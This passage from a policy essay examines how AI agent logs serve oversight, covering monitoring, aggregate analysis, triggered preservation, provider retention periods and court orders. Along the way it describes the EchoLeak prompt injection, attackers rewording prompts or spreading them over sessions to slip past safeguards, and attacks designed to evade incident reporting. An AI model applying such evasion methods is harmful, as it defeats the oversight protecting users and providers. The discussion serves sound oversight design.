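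The researchers would measure conduct by counting the landlords who claimed more than $10. Because they would know the true damage, they could do this even for the group without a log. To measure silence, they could give each landlord an embarrassing private fact that the agent needs to calculate the deduction correctly. More honest mistakes in one group would suggest that its members had withheld the fact from the agent. To measure evasion, they could offer everyone a slightly worse agent that keeps no record and count how many switch.

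The researchers should also add a fifth group whose logs they keep but the adjudicator can never see. Comparing it with the open group would show the effect of the adjudicator's access alone, because both groups would know the software was recording them. A short quiz would check whether people understood their group's rule, and repeating the game over several months would show whether the effect wears off.

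If open logs reduced false claims while honest landlords kept sharing the private fact, the case for full court access would be much stronger. If honest landlords stopped sharing it and dishonest ones switched agents, open logs would hurt honest landlords instead of dishonest ones. A restricted log would be appealing if landlords were as candid with it as with no log. If landlords behaved the same in all the groups, legislators could set incentives aside and choose a rule based on who deserves the evidence.

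Experiments with small sums can't show what people would do when they risk losing a home or going to prison, so a provider would need to follow up with real users. It could vary how long it keeps logs and who holds the key, as long as it told users the truth about both and warned them that a court might order it to preserve their data, as one ordered OpenAI to do. The provider would need about 3,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share who make false claims, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 35,000 in each group to detect a fall from 1% to 0.8%.

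## How much of the record oversight needs

If overseers can manage with a smaller record, a landlord has less reason to word her instructions with a future judge in mind, or to switch to an agent that keeps no log. How small the record can be depends on what the overseer is trying to do. Stopping a payment requires different information from finding out why an agent misread thousands of dates last year.

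| Oversight job | Data needed | Link to a person | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping harm as it happens | The action the agent is about to take, its permissions and its recent steps | An account that the provider can pause | Usually minutes, but weeks for attacks spread over many sessions |
| Investigating an incident | Everything the agent read, wrote and did, and the software version | A code in place of the name | Until someone notices the incident and examines it |
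| Spotting patterns across users | Totals, or a sample of logs | None for research, an account for enforcement | Years, for slow harms |
| Assigning blame | The instruction, the approvals and the disputed action | A named user | Until the dispute ends or the deadline for suing passes |

Investigations need the most data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace incidents to flaws in the system, conditions around the task (such as a vague request or a malicious web page) and errors the agent makes. They match each type of record to the causes it can reveal. The user's prompts mainly help reveal conditions around the task, while the model's actions and reasoning traces can help reveal all three, although AISI's tests showed how much a trace can leave out.

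Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their case study. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. To learn why the assistant complied, an investigator would need the email, the prompts inside the system, the trace and the output, but not the mailbox owner's name. They recommend that providers store complete logs for an initial period with anonymised user identifiers, and keep them longer if an investigation requires it. Anonymised identifiers would protect the landlord from a curious investigator, but not from the tenant.

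### Monitoring without storage

Software can check an agent's actions as they happen without storing anything. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without keeping a chat history. This kind of checking works best for clear rules, such as spending caps or limits on which tools an agent may use. If the software detects a suspicious action, the provider can pause the agent until the user confirms.

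A live monitor catches only what its designers can describe in advance. Nobody would have programmed it to compare the date of a repair quote with the start of a tenancy until someone found that fault in stored logs. After that, the provider could add the check and protect later users without keeping their logs. Stored logs are therefore most useful for discovering new kinds of failure, and overseers may not need everyone's logs for that.

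Monitoring each request separately also misses attacks that consist of many harmless-looking requests. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for business customers who otherwise had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, hoping one version gets past the safeguards.

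In August OpenAI said it could detect such patterns without keeping customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software examines related conversations together, either on servers the customer controls or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar system in September and opened it for public testing in November. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

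In these systems, "zero retention" means the provider keeps no copy its staff can read. The conversations still exist under the customer's control, so an opponent in a lawsuit can request them from the customer under Rule 34. The alerts also go to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses wanted their own staff to review them. This works well for a bank worried about stolen passwords or a runaway agent, but badly when the customer is the wrongdoer, since she would be reviewing alerts about herself. OpenAI could at least suspend her account based on its limited signal, though that signal wouldn't explain a misread date.

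Outsiders also can't judge how much the monitoring would miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't said how many days of traffic its software examines at once, so outsiders don't know how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

### Counting conversations instead of reading them

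Overseers who want to spot patterns may not need to read anyone's conversation. An early example is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built at Anthropic to study how people use Claude. It works in several steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
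3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
4. Another check removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right categories. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own.

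To act on a discovery like that, Anthropic has to know which accounts are involved. For safety work, it turns off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to accounts. The private version of Clio is useful for research, but enforcement depends on identifiable records.

Tamkin and colleagues say Clio would also miss a single example of extreme misuse and can't establish what a user intended. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside research groups each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

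Removing names and publishing only summaries doesn't guarantee privacy either. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that summaries protected only by layers of filters can leak private details. They argue for formal mathematical guarantees instead.

A provider could run this kind of analysis, keep the totals, and delete the conversations. A regulator might then learn, years later, that 2% of deposit claims relied on documents older than the tenancy, but only if someone had checked for this before the provider deleted the conversations.

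### Saving the log when something goes wrong

A car's computer saves the last few seconds of data when it detects a jolt. An agent's records could likewise be saved when a live monitor raises an alert, a user reverses what the agent did, or someone the agent dealt with complains. Anthropic already uses one such trigger. On consumer accounts, it keeps a conversation for up to two years if its software flags the conversation for violating the company's rules, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

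The log has to last until something triggers a review, so if the trigger is a complaint, the buffer must cover weeks. It must also reach back to the start of the task to include the instruction. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on agents, and they describe how much further back the log should go as an open research question. If an attacker planted a false instruction in an agent's memory in January and it took effect in August, a thirty-day buffer would record the damage but not its cause. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how incidents are reported can design attacks that stay out of the reports.

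The tenant would also need to be able to trigger the saving, since a landlord who wanted a pretext won't report herself. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching identifiers to agents' outputs, and the tenant could quote the identifier in the email to tell the provider which log to save. To keep people from using complaints to pry into strangers' affairs, the provider could save the log without showing it to the tenant, and delete it after a few months unless he sued.

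### Keeping actions but not conversations

Another option is to keep tool calls, payments and sent messages but delete what the user and the agent wrote to each other. The remaining records are often sufficient to find a fault in the software, because engineers can rerun the agent on the same repair quote with their own neutral instruction. They don't need the landlord's instruction unless its wording helped cause the error.

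Pustozerova and colleagues would keep much more, including the reasoning and as much as possible of the text available to the model at each step. They argue that text an attacker has manipulated may exist only briefly while the agent runs, so investigators can't recover it later. This is a strong argument for keeping the material an agent retrieves from web pages, emails and its own memory, but a weaker one for keeping the user's side of the conversation as long, since attackers rarely reach an agent through its own user.

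Deleting the conversation also protects the landlord less than it seems to, because the record of her agent's actions would still include its search terms. An email search for "old repairs, any date" would suggest what she had asked for. Without the conversation, overseers often couldn't tell whether the user had ordered what the agent did.

### Harms that surface late

Deleting every log after thirty days is simple, and it gives nobody a reason to treat a missing record as a sign of guilt. But it disadvantages people who discover the harm later, because the logs are gone. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems may be too short to reveal a slow attack.

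Developers can keep some useful records for years without exposing users. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a history of changes to each version of the software and give investigators access to the version involved in an incident. An investigator who can rerun last year's agent can test it for a date problem even if every user's log is gone.

A random sample of logs with identifying details removed would help too. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks and misreads a date in one out of every thousand. A 1% sample would contain about ten of the thousand failures, probably enough to show that the fault exists. But it would have only a one in a hundred chance of including any particular tenant's case. Removing identifying details from agents' logs is difficult, so the provider would have to guard even the sample closely.

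Ezell and colleagues would also let providers keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases on a user's account. Those tasks are much of what people want consumer agents to do, so the exception could cover most logs.

None of this helps a person who needs her own record. If an agent rejected her job application because of a bias discovered two years later, totals could prove the bias, but she might still need her own file to show that it was why she was rejected. A legislature has to decide whether cases like hers justify keeping everyone's file. They probably do in hiring, where a company uses the agent to judge other people. The justification is much weaker for a private person's shopping and email.

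### What providers keep now

Retention periods vary widely between providers and account types. Most of the figures below come from the companies' own policies, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures come from the review by Mireshghallah and Li.

| Service | Usual retention | Exceptions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
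| Claude, consumer chats and coding-agent sessions | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, or up to 5 years in de-identified form if she allows training | 2 years if flagged, 7 years for safety scores, 5 years for feedback | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| ChatGPT, consumer chats | Up to 30 days after deletion, and up to 30 days for temporary chats | Longer for security or legal reasons | Mireshghallah and Li, autumn 2025 |
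| Gemini, consumer chats | 18 months by default | 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them | Mireshghallah and Li, autumn 2025 |
| Claude, business use through the programming interface | Up to 30 days | Nothing under a zero-retention agreement, longer to enforce rules or obey the law | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Claude's most capable models, business use | At least 30 days | Temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers | Anthropic, November 2026 |
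| OpenAI's programming interface with zero retention | Nothing once OpenAI has processed the request | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | OpenAI, August 2026 |

Anthropic's consumer policy treats sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, like chats. It sets no separate retention period for screenshots, although one screenshot can reveal more than a whole conversation.

Consumers usually get the least protective terms. Businesses can choose zero retention or storage under their own keys, but Mireshghallah and Li found that even a paid personal subscription often leaves the default rules unchanged. Anthropic's 30-day requirement in June made no difference to consumers because the company was already keeping their conversations. More than 100 business customers then helped design the alternative. A landlord with a personal subscription has no such influence, and she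 is less likely than a bank to have a lawyer when someone demands her log.

### When a court suspends deletion

A court order overrides all of these schedules. When a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs in 2025, chats that users had deleted stayed on the company's servers for months. But as Mireshghallah and Li note, the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI had never stored their data, so it had nothing to preserve.

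Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) suggested that OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. The drawback is that the newspapers suing OpenAI would then have had less evidence.

A thirty-day limit still helps, because a court order can't bring back what the provider deleted before the order arrived. But a provider that relies on deletion should assume that a court may stop it from deleting, and should avoid collecting anything it would be unwilling to hold for a year. The riskiest entries for users, such as full screenshots and unrelated emails, are best left on the user's own device or never recorded.

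Storing the log with the customer doesn't avoid the problem, because a customer facing a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant entries too.

### The deposit case under each rule

Suppose the tenant complains to the provider and threatens to sue within a week of receiving the claim, and an investigator starts looking into misread dates a year later.

| Rule | What the investigator finds | What the tenant's lawyer finds |
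|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring, nothing stored | Any alerts the monitor raised | The message, the old quote in the landlord's mailbox, and her testimony |
| Totals only | The share of claims based on old quotes, if someone counted them | The same as with live monitoring |
| Complaints save the log | Full logs of disputed tasks, if the provider still has them | All five entries |
| Actions kept, conversations deleted | The searches, quotes and messages from every task | What the agent did and which approval setting applied, but not what she asked for |
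| Everything deleted after thirty days | Only logs that someone preserved in time | All five entries, if the landlord or the provider preserves them |

A combination of rules would serve the investigator and the tenant's lawyer better than any single rule. The provider could keep the full log for thirty days, or longer if someone complains, and after that keep only totals, a small sample and the old software versions. The investigator could find the date fault without knowing who the landlord is. The tenant's lawyer would get the landlord's instruction because the tenant acted quickly. If he had waited forty days, the lawyer would have only the message, the quote and whatever the landlord admitted under oath, which is about what he would have had if she had searched her mailbox herself.
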